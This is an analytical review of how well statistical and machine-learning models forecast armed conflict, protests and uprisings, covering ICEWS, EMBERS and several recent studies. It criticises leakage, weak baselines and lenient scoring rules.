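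The bigger problem is that the test counted a crisis in every quarter it lasted. Suppose that six of the 29 countries have insurgencies, and that halfway through the year one ends and another begins elsewhere. A rule that copies each country's situation from six months earlier would reach 97% accuracy over the year, with 92% recall and 92% precision. Those scores are well above all three targets, but the rule would give no warning of the new insurgency.

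The same problem affects the best results from the project. Ward, Metternich and colleagues (2012), in *Stepping into the Future*, built a separate model for each kind of crisis and reported AUCs of 0.92 to 0.98 for three-month-ahead forecasts on held-out data. They acknowledged that researchers who try many versions of a model can end up fitting it to the held-out data as well, which they called "second-order over-fitting". They therefore also tested the insurgency model on data from the first three months of 2011, which they received only after finishing the model. It gave the highest risks to India and the Philippines, and both had insurgencies. But these were already under way, so the copying rule would have picked both countries too.

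WIRED criticized ICEWS in 2011 for missing the Arab Spring, but the project covered only Asia at the time, as Predictive Heuristics' *Prediction versus Explanation?* (2013) pointed out. A more serious objection is that Lockheed Martin advertises an overall accuracy of more than 80%, which means little without the base rate and the accuracy of a simple rule for comparison. *Prediction of Intrastate Conflict Using State Structural Factors and Events Data* covered 25 countries in half-month periods, about 6% of which had crises. Its accuracy was usually above 90%, but a model that never predicted a crisis would have reached about 94%. The study concluded that its precision and recall were too low for practical use.

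Some researchers have used event data to forecast conflict onsets directly. *Predicting Intra-State Conflict Onset* compared the events before each new conflict with the average pattern before periods of peace, and reported more than 75% accuracy one and two months ahead. But it tested the method on only a sample of the peaceful periods, so precision would be lower in real use than in this test.

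*Predicting armed conflict using protest data* (Rød, Hegre and Leis, 2025) gives better evidence that protests help forecast armed conflict. It compares nine models for small areas of Africa with baselines that used each area's history of conflict. Adding protests substantially improved forecasts of both new and ongoing conflict. Models that accounted for government repression, political institutions or economic development did better than models that treated all protests alike, which makes sense because most protests don't lead to armed conflict. The result is persuasive because the baselines already used conflict history, so the improvement can't come from simply predicting that past conflict will continue.

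### Leakage and testing in time order

*A Global Early-Warning System for Political Instability Using Machine Learning* (2026), a preprint, reports an AUC of 0.95, far above the scores of the other worldwide models. It tested five methods on 5,830 country-years from 2000–2023, of which 662 (11.4%) had instability events. The best method was a random forest, which combines the predictions of many decision trees.

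A score that high can result from leakage, which occurs when a model is trained on information that a forecaster would not have had. Suppose researchers divide country-years at random, so that Syria's 2013 and 2015 go into the training data and its 2014 goes into the test data. Population and GDP per capita usually change slowly, so a random forest can learn that a combination of values found almost only in Syria goes with instability. It can then get 2014 right using the data for 2013 and 2015, but a forecaster in 2013 would not have had the 2015 data.

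The preprint's abstract doesn't specify how the data were divided, so it is unclear whether this happened, but there are reasons for caution. Population and GDP per capita are among the model's most important variables, and together they nearly identify a country. The events are also about six times as common as onsets in the Task Force data, so they probably include continuing crises or much smaller ones. The preprint also claims to identify risks 6–12 months in advance, which is hard to do with one row of data per year.

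The preprint's count of 265 countries and territories is also suspicious, because the United Nations has only 193 members. The World Bank's indicator files, which are among the preprint's sources, list a little over 210 countries and territories and nearly 50 aggregates, such as "Sub-Saharan Africa" and "High income", for a total close to 265. The data set also has exactly 22 rows for each of the 265 entries, which suggests that nobody removed places with missing or unsuitable data. The data probably include aggregates, though the abstract doesn't confirm this.

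Any regional aggregates in the data would make the task easier, because a model can recognise a region by its huge population and learn that it never has an event. But the effect would be small. If 48 of the entries were aggregates that the model always ranked below the real events, an AUC of 0.90 for actual countries would rise to only 0.92. Randomly dividing the data into training and test sets could inflate the score much more.

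The standard protection against leakage is to train a model only on earlier data and test it only on later data, but this isn't enough if the test period is short. Soltani, Springman and Wibbels (2025), in *New Approaches to Forecasting Civil Violence and Geopolitical Crises*, first trained a model of new armed conflicts on past data and tested it on July to December 2023. It achieved a perfect AUC of 1.0, but the test period contained only one onset, in Mali, so the model needed to rank only one case correctly.

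They then used temporal cross-validation, similar to the year-by-year test Goldstone and colleagues used in 2010. The model trains on data up to a certain date and forecasts the months that follow, then the date moves forward and the process repeats. With 67 onsets to predict, the AUC for forecasts three months ahead fell from 1.0 to 0.68. The area under the precision-recall curve was 0.03, compared with about 0.01 for a model with no skill. For forecasts six months ahead, the AUC was 0.61.

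Soltani and colleagues had more success predicting a different target, the start of a serious travel warning from the US State Department. Their forecasts three months ahead had an AUC of 0.87 and a precision-recall area of 0.26, against a precision-recall area of 0.01 for a model with no skill. The precision-recall area rose to 0.54 when forecasts also counted as correct if the warning began a month early or late.

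But travel warnings depend on officials' decisions as well as on events, and this model may also have a data leak. New warnings jumped in 2020 because of COVID-19, so the team added a variable marking countries with a pandemic-related travel warning. Unless that variable uses only warnings issued before the forecast date, it gives the model part of the outcome it is supposed to predict.

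## Models of protest and mass uprisings tested on past data

Some models of protest forecast mass uprisings by country and year, and others forecast protests in a given month or on a given day. Most predict whether unrest will be present, regardless of whether it has already begun. Their scores therefore combine the ability to predict that existing unrest will continue with the much rarer ability to predict new unrest in quiet places.

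The copying rule that could have beaten DARPA's targets for ICEWS would also score well at predicting outcomes like these. Suppose that 15 of 100 countries have an armed conflict and six have a mass unarmed uprising, roughly the shares in NAVCO for 1995–2013. Each year one war ends and another begins elsewhere, while two uprisings end and two others begin. A forecaster who copies last year's list will correctly name 14 of the 15 wars and four of the six uprisings. For a yes-or-no forecast, the AUC is the average of recall and the share of quiet cases left unflagged, so this rule scores 0.96 for wars and 0.82 for uprisings. But it misses every new war and uprising, and among countries that were quiet last year its AUC is 0.5, the same as chance.

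### Uprisings by country and year

Chenoweth and Ulfelder avoided this problem by predicting only the onset of nonviolent uprisings. They turned four kinds of theory into short lists of variables and tested how well each list forecast cases held out of the training data. Grievance theories hold that people rise up because they are badly off or badly treated, and modernization theory holds that economic development creates a public that demands more of its rulers. Resource mobilization theory emphasizes the organizations and money a movement can draw on. Political opportunity theory emphasizes openings in the political system, and its variables gave the best forecasts.

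The best model in *When the Levee Breaks* (Pinckney and RezaeeDaryakenari, 2022) had an AUC of only about 0.75. If its scores for onsets and quiet cases follow bell curves of equal width, it could catch 68% of onsets while wrongly flagging 32% of quiet country-years. With onsets in about 2% of country-years, roughly one warning in 24 would be correct, compared with about one in 50 for a random list.

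Chenoweth and Ulfelder then combined the strongest variables from all four theories to forecast uprisings in 2011 and 2012. The results were mixed, and the two researchers concluded that the choices of the people involved mattered more in these uprisings than the conditions in their countries. Two years is a short test, and 2011 was unusual because uprisings spread from one Arab country to the next.

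Pinckney and RezaeeDaryakenari tried to improve forecasts with more data and more flexible methods. Using 2,065 country-years, they trained models on 1995–2008 and tested their one-year-ahead forecasts on the years that followed. They compared eight algorithms and five ways of combining them. One set of models used only conditions that change slowly, such as population, GDP per person, democracy, ethnic and religious diversity and respect for human rights. A second set added yearly event counts from ICEWS, and a third instead added whether the country already had a conflict.

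Among models that did not use data on existing conflicts, the highest AUC was 0.98 for armed conflict and 0.83 for unarmed uprisings. Pinckney and RezaeeDaryakenari describe the 0.83 as an improvement of about seven points on Chenoweth and Ulfelder's 0.75. However, the 0.75 was for predicting the onset of uprisings, while the 0.83 was for predicting any year with an uprising, including uprisings that had begun earlier. The latter is easier, which could explain some or all of the improvement.

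The 0.83 was also the highest of 26 scores on the same test data, which probably included only a few dozen country-years with an uprising. Some of its advantage over the other methods may therefore be luck.

Better algorithms improved accuracy when the target stayed the same. Methods based on decision trees beat logistic regression, the field's traditional method, by 12 to 26 points on the area under the precision-recall curve. But, as in the Syria example earlier, decision trees can identify individual countries from values that change slowly, and here ethnic diversity, religious diversity and population were among the most important variables. A tree can learn that a country with a certain mix of values had campaigns before 2009 and predict more of them afterwards. This is a legitimate forecast, but it relies on countries continuing to behave as they did before, even though the model is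 not given last year's outcome.

Pinckney and RezaeeDaryakenari acknowledge that the event counts may sometimes simply reflect a conflict that is already under way. They also note that models given the previous year's conflicts often forecast onsets poorly, although these models were among the most accurate overall.

The Arab uprisings are the best available test of how well the model could forecast uprisings in quiet countries. This table shows its 2011 forecasts, made from 2010 data, for the countries where NAVCO records an unarmed uprising in 2011, plus Algeria.

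| Country | Forecast chance of an unarmed uprising | What NAVCO records for 2011 |
|---|---|---|
| Morocco | 97.5% | Unarmed uprising |
| Egypt | 50.7% | Unarmed uprising |
| Algeria | 7.5% | Armed conflict |
| Tunisia | 0.3% | Unarmed uprising |
| Bahrain | 0.2% | Unarmed uprising |
| Jordan | 0.1% | Unarmed uprising |
| Iran | 0.1% | Unarmed uprising |
| Syria | 0% | Unarmed uprising |

Nine other countries in the region had forecasts of 0.04% or lower, and none of them had an unarmed uprising. Yemen and Libya had no forecasts because of missing data. The paper also gives a second figure for Iran, 4.5%, which would change the ranking only slightly.

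At any reasonable threshold, the model would have warned of two of the seven uprisings. The forecast for Egypt is impressive, but the one for Morocco is so high that the model had probably learned it from earlier years of unrest there. Still, the AUC for these 17 countries is 0.85, slightly higher than the model's score for the whole world, because AUC depends only on the order of the forecasts. Tunisia's 0.3% counts as a success because it is higher than Lebanon's 0.04%, though no official would have acted on either number.

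Two International Monetary Fund economists, Hlatshwayo and Redl (2021), used a similar approach for social unrest more broadly. In *Forecasting Social Unrest*, they trained decision-tree models on hundreds of indicators to predict unrest a year ahead. Vargas Sainz and Berón Curti (2026) report in *From Seasonality to Semantics* that the most robust predictors were past unrest, food price inflation and mobile phone ownership. Using past unrest as a predictor again relies on unrest persisting where it has already occurred. Mobile phone ownership may have helped people to organise, but it also rose almost everywhere over the same years, so it could partly be a proxy for the date. Food prices are more promising as a warning sign because they can jump within months in a country that has been calm.

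### Why wars are easier to forecast

Pinckney and RezaeeDaryakenari found armed conflict easier to predict than unarmed uprisings with every set of variables. Much of the gap probably comes from how long each lasts, since civil wars often go on for many years and uprisings tend to end much sooner. The copying rule described above scores 14 points higher for wars than for uprisings, close to the 15-point gap between the best models.

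The most influential variable for armed conflict supports this explanation. It is a score for how well a government protects people from abuses such as torture and political killings. Governments fighting a rebellion usually commit more of these abuses, so a bad score may reflect a war that has already started.

Models of new armed conflicts have had lower AUCs than the 0.75 for new uprisings. Soltani and colleagues' model scored 0.68 three months ahead, and Fearon and Laitin's scored 0.65 on data from 2000–2009. These studies cover different periods and units, so the comparison is rough, but it gives no reason to think that new wars are much easier to predict than new uprisings.

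There are still good reasons to expect uprisings to be hard to predict. An armed group has to recruit fighters and obtain weapons, and before a full war it often carries out small attacks that event data can record. But a protest crowd can grow from hundreds to hundreds of thousands within days, partly because people hide their opposition until they see others protesting. Even organisers can be surprised. The Egyptian protest leader Wael Ghonim did not expect the response to the January 2011 demonstrations.

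Pinckney and RezaeeDaryakenari distinguish slow-moving conditions, medium-term patterns such as a series of strikes, and the specific events that trigger an uprising, such as Mohammed Bouazizi setting himself on fire in Tunisia. A list of past triggers would be hard to compile for every country and of little use to a model, because countless acts of desperation lead to nothing. The researchers expect triggers to remain mostly unpredictable, but argue that a trigger is only likely to start an uprising where tension has been building for a long time. If so, a forecaster could identify the countries at risk without knowing when an uprising would start.

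The researchers also tested whether older methods caused the weak results on uprisings. Newer algorithms improved the forecasts of both kinds of conflict but did not close the gap between them. The researchers therefore suspect the main problem is that the variables commonly used in research on nonviolent resistance explain relatively little.

Labels also cause some of the errors. The model missed most consistently in Spain, because NAVCO reclassified the campaign for Basque independence as nonviolent from 2010 to 2013. No mass uprising took place there, so those four misses are weak evidence of how well the model predicts one. The model also gave Egypt a high risk for 2012, which counted as a false alarm because NAVCO has no campaign for that year, even though large protests against the military government continued throughout 2012.

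### Monthly protest in autocracies

Yearly forecasts do not show the month in which a protest will occur, so Oswald used the number of edits to Wikipedia pages to predict protest in 93 autocracies month by month. He chose 48 kinds of page for each country, on subjects including central banking, religion, women's rights and censorship. He argues that when a subject becomes contentious, people dispute it online and edit its page more often, sometimes before they protest.

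For example, edits to the page on women's rights in Iran rose sharply around hunger strikes, prison sentences and the deaths of activists, and women's rights later became one of the main causes of the country's protest movement. However, the median number of edits to a page in a month is zero or one, while a few pages had around 800 in a single month. Vandalism or a quarrel between two editors could also cause a jump in edits.

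Oswald compared the Wikipedia model with one based on past protest, then combined the two. The combined model was often his best, and it improved the forecasts for many but not all of the test periods and measures. The edits therefore seem to contain some information that past protest does not, but the gain was too inconsistent to say that they reliably improve a forecast. All of the models performed worse on 2019 than on the other test periods.

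Monthly protest counts also tend to persist. Some autocracies have dozens of protests every month and others almost none, so a model can score well by telling the two groups apart. Oswald's comparison with a baseline of past protest partly addresses this, because the baseline can also tell them apart. But the comparison doesn't show whether Wikipedia data helps in a country that had no protests in the previous months. Oswald notes that forecasts based on past violence tend to predict calm until violence has begun, and he hopes online data will correct this.

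Oswald also tested the model on pro-government rallies, which are much rarer than opposition protests. He reasoned that if edits reflect an argument between two sides, they should predict protests by both, and the model did reasonably well on both. But he notes that autocrats often organise rallies in response to opposition. Anything that predicts opposition protests would therefore predict some of the rallies too, so the rally test adds less independent support than it appears to.

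### Daily roadblocks in Bolivia

Protesters in Bolivia often block roads, and a long series of blockades can cause shortages of food and medicine. Vargas Sainz and Berón Curti tried to forecast whether protesters would block at least one of six main routes on each of the next seven days. They took past roadblocks from official road records, and their models used almost 387,000 news items from 2020 to 2026.

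The researchers started with a seasonal model, which fits trends and patterns by day of the week and time of year. To add the news, they used a language model to turn each headline into a list of 384 numbers representing its meaning. They averaged these lists for each day, giving more weight to headlines about roadblocks. For every day from August 2021 to June 2026, they retrained the models on earlier days only. This kept later data from leaking into training, which can inflate a country-level model's score.

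| Model | AUC, one day ahead | Three days ahead | Seven days ahead |
|---|---|---|---|
| Seasonal patterns | 0.628 | 0.612 | 0.604 |
| Seasonal patterns and news | 0.677 | 0.613 | 0.578 |
| News alone | 0.514 | 0.459 | 0.438 |
| Past roadblocks alone (SARIMA) | 0.704 | 0.628 | 0.606 |

Adding news text improved the seasonal model's ranking one day ahead, but made no difference three days ahead and made the ranking worse seven days ahead. News on its own was close to useless. SARIMA, a standard statistical method that used only the record of past roadblocks, had the highest AUC of the four models at all three horizons. At each model's best threshold for the next day, SARIMA caught 565 of the 725 days with roadblocks and gave 480 false alarms, while the seasonal model with news caught 564 and gave 538.

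Vargas Sainz and Berón Curti nevertheless prefer the model with news, because its probabilities were more reliable. Its Brier score for the next day was 0.220, against 0.247 for the seasonal model and 0.223 for SARIMA. Roadblocks occurred on 41% of days, so a constant forecast of 41% would have scored 0.242. The seasonal model did worse than that, so it is a weak baseline. The model with news improved on the constant forecast by only about 9%, and by the seventh day the improvement was about 1%.

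SARIMA's probabilities were too extreme, and its confident mistakes hurt its scores on measures that penalize them. Adjusting the probabilities to match how often roadblocks actually occurred might correct this weakness. The researchers made such an adjustment to the model that used news but describe none for SARIMA.

Some of the value of the news probably comes from persistence too. The software gave the most weight to headlines confirming that a roadblock was already in place. These provide roughly the same information as the road records used by SARIMA, that protesters have blocked a road today and will probably still be there tomorrow. A better test would add news to a model that already uses past roadblocks. Another of the paper's models was meant to apply a more flexible algorithm to past roadblocks, but its AUC was 0.46 to 0.47 at every horizon, worse than guessing. SARIMA reached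 0.70 with the same record, so that model probably contains an error. It is therefore still unknown how much news would add to a working model of this kind.

These results also depend on the high base rate. For the next day, just over half of the warnings from the model with news were correct, while warning every day would have been correct 41% of the time. That improvement could help a haulage company plan its routes. With a higher threshold, 66% of the warnings were correct, but the model caught only one roadblock day in five. The forecasts cover the six routes together, so they are less useful to a driver on just one of them.

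### Bangladesh's uprising of July 2024

Siddiqui and Roy (2025), in *A Mixed-Methods Analysis of Repression and Mobilization in Bangladesh's July Revolution*, studied the uprising day by day, using ACLED data for the 66 days from 1 June 2024 to the fall of the government on 5 August. Student protests against a quota system for government jobs grew into a national movement in July, and Prime Minister Sheikh Hasina fled the country the day the government fell.

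Siddiqui and Roy's best model forecast the next day's number of protest events and was retrained each day on data from the preceding days. It explained 65% of the variation in the daily numbers, and its average error was about eight events. They conclude that the uprising followed highly predictable patterns.

The 65% is less impressive than it sounds, because it measures the improvement over a forecast that gives the average for the whole test period every day. That forecast is very poor when protests are growing quickly. Suppose a country has 2, 3, 3, 5, 8, 15, 25, 30, 40 and 50 protests on ten successive days. A rule that tomorrow will be the same as today would explain 84% of the variation, even though it never predicts an increase. Siddiqui and Roy do not compare their model with this rule, so most or all of the 65% could come from the similarity between one day's protest count and the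 next.

The strongest predictor was the number of recent events in which the authorities used excessive force against protesters. It accounted for more than 90% of the total variable importance in the best model. Such force can only occur where people are already protesting, and ACLED counts it as a type of protest event, so the variable measures recent protest as well as repression.

Hindsight may also have helped the model. One variable marked "major events", which the researchers picked out by hand after the uprising. They tried several versions of the model and kept the ones with the best forecasts, raising the score from 61% to 65% by choosing the variables more carefully. They also studied these 66 days because an uprising took place in them. There had been earlier protests against the job quotas in Bangladesh, and a fair test would include student movements that faded away, where the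 same model might have given false alarms.

Siddiqui and Roy's other analyses suggest that the uprising would have been very hard to predict. On 16 July police killed a student, Abu Sayeed, and a video of his death spread widely. Before that date, killings in one of the country's eight regions were not reliably followed by more protest there the next day, but afterwards they were. A model trained on data up to 15 July could not have learned this pattern, which drove the rest of the uprising.

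## Live protest alerts scored against later events

EMBERS sent its warnings before the events took place, whereas Siddiqui and Roy built their model of the Bangladesh uprising after they knew how it had ended. The EMBERS scores are probably the fullest public record of live protest forecasts.

The work was part of a funding programme that ran from April 2012 to April 2015, according to IARPA's *Open Source Indicators (OSI)*. Virginia Tech led one of the three teams, according to AFCEA's *Open Source Intelligence Offers Crystal Ball Capability*. Virginia Tech's system, EMBERS, forecast protests in Argentina, Brazil, Chile, Colombia, Ecuador, El Salvador, Mexico, Paraguay, Uruguay and Venezuela. By early 2014 it was sending about 40 warnings a day.

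### How EMBERS produced a warning

Each warning gave a date, a city, the group that would protest (such as students or farmers), the reason, whether the protest would be violent, and a probability. The warnings came from five models that used different data.

The planned-protest model searched news sites, blogs and tweets for announcements, using phrases such as "plan to strike" in several languages. It kept a text only if the sentence containing the phrase also mentioned a future date, and a tweet also needed at least 20 retweets. On Facebook, the model searched for event pages containing the word "protest" or a synonym. Software then converted phrases such as "next Friday" into calendar dates and chose the most likely city. *Capturing Planned Protests from Open Source Indicators* (Muthiah, Huang and colleagues, 2016) gives the example of a Venezuelan article about a student march planned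 for Sunday. The article mentioned several districts and the mayor of a neighbouring town, but the software correctly chose Caracas.

The volume model counted protest-related words in tweets, news and blogs each day. It combined these counts with exchange rates, the number of people using Tor (software that hides a user's identity and location), and event counts from ICEWS and GDELT. From these it estimated the probability of unrest in each country.

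A fixed list of words can miss a new grievance, so another model built its own list. It started with a few words such as "protest" and "march", found tweets containing them, added the words that stood out in those tweets, and repeated the search until the list stopped changing. In 2014 this method detected Venezuelan protests over a toilet paper shortage.

*Forecasting Social Unrest Using Activity Cascades* (Cadena, Korkmaz and colleagues, 2015) tested a model that used the spread of topics on Twitter to forecast next-day protests in Brazil, Mexico and Venezuela. A cascade began when a user's followers posted about the same topic soon after the user did, and it grew when their followers did the same. The model based its forecasts on the size and duration of these cascades.

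The history model used no news or social media. It searched the last three months of MITRE's protest list for combinations of city, reason, group and day of the week that had occurred at least twice, and forecast that they would recur. For example, if teachers in one city had marched over pay on two recent Wednesdays, it would warn of another Wednesday march two weeks ahead.

A final step, called fusion, merged the five sets of warnings. It removed duplicates and filled in missing details with the most common values from past protests. If a warning had an unlikely combination of city, group and reason, the software could replace the city with a nearby one where such protests had been more frequent. As a result, even a warning that began with a tweet could partly reflect the record of past protests. The software then estimated how well each warning would score and dropped the weakest ones.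 Users could adjust this filter to receive more or fewer warnings.

### Scoring a single warning

MITRE gave a quality score of up to 4 to each warning it could match to a real protest, with one point each for the group, the reason, the date and the place. *EMBERS at 4 years* uses a warning sent on 3 March 2013 as an example.

| | Warning | Protest on MITRE's list | Score |
|---|---|---|---|
| Group | Education | Education | 1.0 |
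| Reason | Employment and wages, non-violent | Housing, non-violent | 0.66 |
| Date | 10 March | 8 March | 0.71 |
| Place | Curitiba | Matinhos, 84.5 km away | 0.72 |
| Total | | | 3.09 |

The warning had the wrong city, date and grievance, but it scored above the 3.0 average that IARPA had set as the first-year target.

The score for the reason has three equal parts. The warning received a third of a point because the event was civil unrest, which is true of every protest on the list, and another third for correctly predicting no violence. It lost only the third for the grievance. The date score falls by a seventh of a point for each day of error, reaching zero at a week. The place score falls steadily with distance, reaching zero at 300 kilometres. Ramakrishnan and colleagues describe an even more lenient version in which the place score never fell below 0.33. Under that version, the Matinhos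 warning would have scored 0.80 instead of 0.72.

EMBERS's highest average score at any of IARPA's three checkpoints was 3.4, the same score a warning would get if it named the right group and reason but was off by two days and 95 kilometres.

### Results against IARPA's targets

IARPA set targets for months 12, 24 and 36 of the programme. The table gives the results EMBERS achieved, with the targets in brackets.

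| Measure | Month 12 | Month 24 | Month 36 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Precision | 0.59 (0.50) | 0.94 (0.65) | 0.87 (0.80) |
| Recall | 0.80 (0.50) | 0.65 (0.65) | 0.79 (0.80) |
| Average lead time in days | 3.9 (1) | 7.5 (3) | 9.8 (7) |
| Average quality score, out of 4 | 2.57 (3.0) | 3.1 (3.25) | 3.4 (3.5) |
| Probability score, out of 1 | 0.72 (0.60) | 0.89 (0.70) | 0.88 (0.85) |

EMBERS met the targets for precision, lead time and probability at all three checkpoints. It narrowly missed the final recall target, and it missed the quality target each time.

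The probability score is the reversed Brier score, averaged over the warnings EMBERS sent. EMBERS scored 0.89 in month 24, when its precision was 94%. Giving every warning a probability of 94% would have scored 0.94. A constant probability equal to the precision would also have scored slightly higher than EMBERS in month 12 (0.76) and month 36 (0.89). This comparison slightly favors the constant, because nobody knew the precision in advance. Ramakrishnan and colleagues found that warnings with higher probabilities did come true more often. But a system could meet IARPA's target without probabilities that distinguished warnings that came true from those that didn't.

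### How much the matching rules helped

A precision of 94% means MITRE could pair 94% of the warnings with a protest on its list. Each warning could match only one protest, and the scoring software chose the set of pairs with the highest total quality.

Suppose a country has 100 protests spread over a month. Under the looser matching rule (same country, within seven days), nearly all of 100 warnings with random dates and cities would each match a different protest, so precision and recall would both be close to 100%. With 200 random warnings, precision would fall to about 50% and recall would stay near 100%. In a country with many protests, precision and recall under this rule depend mostly on how close the number of warnings is to the number of protests.

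Ramakrishnan and colleagues' country results for one month fit this pattern. In seven of the ten countries, either precision or recall was exactly 100%. In Brazil, EMBERS predicted every protest, but only 45% of its warnings came true, so it sent more than two warnings for every protest. In Paraguay, all of its warnings came true, but it predicted only 65% of the protests, so it sent about two warnings for every three protests. Some of these countries probably had few protests that month, which makes a perfect score more likely by chance, but the same pattern in Mexico and Argentina is harder to explain that way.

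EMBERS sent 1.36 warnings per protest in month 12, 0.69 in month 24 and 0.91 in month 36, calculated as recall divided by precision. Its precision rose from 59% to 94% between months 12 and 24, while the number of warnings per protest halved. A system can raise its precision a good deal just by sending fewer warnings. Better models may have contributed, and the average quality score did rise over the same period.

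*EMBERS at 4 years* doesn't specify whether the headline figures used the looser rule or the stricter one, which has a 300-kilometre limit. Even the stricter rule is easy to satisfy near a big city. A warning for Mexico City could match a protest in Puebla, Querétaro or Morelia. If protests occur at random on one day in five within that 300-kilometre area, a warning for any date has a 96% chance of falling within seven days of one.

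The planned-protest model provides the best evidence that the dates and places were meaningful. Muthiah and colleagues scored it for March 2014 using the stricter rule. The average scores for warnings from news and blogs imply that they were about one day and 57 kilometres away from the protests they matched. When the team shortened the permitted gap from seven days to one, the scores fell only slightly. The scoring software picks the best-fitting pairs, which makes the warnings look somewhat more accurate than they were, but scores for random warnings would have fallen much more under the one-day limit.

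### Comparison with simple baselines

Ramakrishnan and colleagues found that EMBERS's average quality score was about 0.4 points higher than that of the three-month baseline rule under the looser matching and 1.0 higher under the stricter matching. The larger advantage makes sense, because a system with real information about where protests will happen should gain from a test that penalizes distant matches. However, the paper gives few details of this comparison, and neither of the two main EMBERS papers reports the three-month rule's overall precision and recall, which would show how much of EMBERS's 94% a forecaster could have achieved with that rule.

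*EMBERS at 4 years* also counts the warnings that were right in every respect. Between April and November 2013, EMBERS produced almost twice as many of these as the three-month rule, but never more than about 70 in a month. It was sending an average of roughly 800 warnings a month across all the kinds of event it covered, so probably fewer than one in ten was exactly right.

Ramakrishnan and colleagues also published the average quality score of each model for one month.

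| Model | Average quality score, out of 4 |
|---|---|
| Planned protest | 2.76 |
| Volume | 2.88 |
| Expanding word list | 2.97 |
| Cascades | 3.0 |
| History | 3.0 |
| All models after fusion | 3.11 |

The history model, which repeated recent patterns, scored at least as well as each model that used tweets and news. The comparison favours it somewhat, because it issued warnings only for protests that had already recurred, and those are the easiest to describe correctly. The other models were useful mainly for catching protests that the history model would miss, but adding all of them raised quality by only 0.11 points.

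The strongest claims for EMBERS concern surprising events. The team used the previous three months to estimate how many protests to expect for each combination of country, group and reason, and called a combination surprising if its total was more than five standard deviations above that estimate. Thirteen cases qualified between May 2013 and October 2014, including the Brazilian protests of June 2013 and the Venezuelan student protests of February 2014. EMBERS caught a larger share of these protests than the three-month estimate did.

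This test was almost certain to favour EMBERS because the team selected events that the previous three months did not predict, then compared EMBERS with a rule that uses only those three months. Four of the 13 cases, including Venezuela in March 2014, also came one month after a surprising event in the same country. Simply assuming that next week would resemble this week would have predicted much of the unrest in those cases. The team reported recall for the 13 cases but not the number of false alarms about surges. In a separate analysis, Ramakrishnan and colleagues found that EMBERS beat the three-month rule by nearly 0.5 quality points in months with major uprisings, but did about as well as the rule in ordinary months such as November 2013.

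### Announced protests and lead time

Much of EMBERS's success came from finding announcements of upcoming protests. Muthiah and colleagues checked a sample of 288 protests by hand and found that organisers or the media had announced 225 of them (78%) beforehand, while only 49 were clearly spontaneous. Organisers usually want a large crowd, so they have to tell people when and where to come.

In March 2014, the planned-protest model predicted 51% of protests, and 73% of its warnings came true. Results varied widely by country. In Venezuela, where students were organising marches almost daily, it predicted 69% of protests and 99% of its warnings came true. In Argentina, it predicted 80% of protests, but only 36% of its warnings came true. It predicted 27% of protests in Mexico and 3% in El Salvador. The team attributed the poor results in smaller countries to their smaller presence on social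 media.

EMBERS forecast a violent protest in Caracas for 18 February 2014, using an article published the day before. Opposition supporters had already announced a march to the Interior Ministry for that date, and three people had died in clashes the previous week. An analyst who followed Venezuela would have known about the march, but the warning could have been useful to an analyst responsible for ten countries, who might not have known.

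This model's average lead time was 4.1 days in March 2014, while the whole system averaged 7.5 days at about the same time. Some of the difference probably comes from the history model, which always sent its warnings two weeks ahead. Its forecasts that a regular protest will happen again have a long lead time but are not very informative. IARPA's summary of the programme reports an average lead time of eight days for unrest but no precision or recall, so readers could easily mistake the eight days for advance notice of unexpected unrest.

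### What social media added

The team also tested the system without some of its sources.

| Change when the team removed | Precision | Recall | Lead time | Quality score |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Social media | +79% | −33% | +30% | +8% |
| News and blogs | +35% | −14% | −55% | −16% |

These changes are relative, so a system with 50% precision and 80% recall would have had about 90% precision and 54% recall after losing social media. Since precision can't exceed 100%, the full system's precision in this test must have been 56% or less, far below the 87% and 94% in the main results. The team may have run the test with less filtering, so the results may not apply to the system that IARPA scored.

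The two changes imply that removing social media cut the number of warnings by about 63% but the number of protests caught by only 33%. Social media therefore supplied most of the warnings in this test, and its warnings came true about half as often as the average warning. Social media still gave the only warning for a third of the protests the full system caught.

Removing news and blogs from EMBERS cut its average lead time by more than half, which goes against the popular idea that Twitter gives the earliest signs of unrest. The EMBERS team explained that unions and other organisers tend to announce protests through established media, while social media is mostly daily conversation.

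### Protests that EMBERS missed

In June 2013, a rise in Brazilian bus fares from 3 to 3.20 reais led to the country's largest protests in decades. EMBERS did not forecast their start. Once the protests were under way, it forecast their growth in number and spread between cities. About 68% of its warnings in that period came from the planned-protest model. It warned of a protest at the Confederations Cup semi-final in Fortaleza a day before some 5,000 people clashed with police there.

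The 2014 paper presents this as a successful forecast of the rise in protests, while *EMBERS at 4 years* lists the onset among the system's misses. Both are fair because they concern different tasks. It is much easier to follow a movement that is already organising in public than to predict which fare increase will start one. The team later classed the Brazilian protests as an event with a known cause and unpredictable timing.

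In Mexico, protests spread after 43 students disappeared in September 2014. EMBERS forecast an increase in early October about three days ahead, but it missed two surges later that month. It also forecast far too few protests for the huge peak on 1 December, the anniversary of President Enrique Peña Nieto's inauguration. It had predicted a nationwide protest for that day but had not identified which cities would take part. One of the main reasons was that organisers used the hashtag #1Dmx and the software did not recognise "1D" as a date.

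EMBERS detected the start of the March 2015 protests in Brazil but missed their sudden growth because of a software update. About a million people demonstrated against President Dilma Rousseff over corruption at the state oil company. The team had recently switched to a new program for interpreting dates. It didn't support Portuguese, so the team had translated its Spanish rules, and the translated rules failed on ordinary phrases such as "in fourteen days". The planned-protest model depends on dates, so its performance in Brazil dropped sharply until language experts helped correct the rules. A back-test run with the repaired software would not show this failure.

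EMBERS correctly predicted the start of a Colombian truckers' strike in February 2015 but overestimated the number of protests on 11 and 12 February.

The team chose all of these cases itself, though it was unusually open about its misses. Only the monthly scores come from an independent evaluator, and they depend on which protests the newspapers reported.

### Other official forecasting programmes

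IARPA's next programme, Mercury, looked for ways to forecast political crises, terrorism and disease outbreaks in Arabic-speaking countries from intercepted foreign communications. IARPA's *Mercury* justifies the programme by saying that public data had already been shown to forecast civil unrest accurately, citing ICEWS and the programme that funded EMBERS, but it gives no results for Mercury itself. In July 2018, IARPA (2018) also announced the Mercury Challenge, a public competition covering eight countries in the Middle East and North Africa. ExecutiveGov's *IARPA Seeks Automated Event Forecasting Tech via 'Mercury Challenge'* reported that the targets included non-violent unrest. IARPA planned to score entries over three periods.

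In 2016 Andrew Hallman, a senior CIA official, told a conference that the agency could in some instances anticipate unrest three to five days ahead, according to Nextgov's *CIA Can Anticipate Social Unrest 'Three to Five Days' Out* (2016). The claim is plausible, since EMBERS had an average lead time of nearly four days in its first year. But it came without published scores, so people outside the agency can't tell how often it anticipated unrest or how many of its warnings were false alarms.

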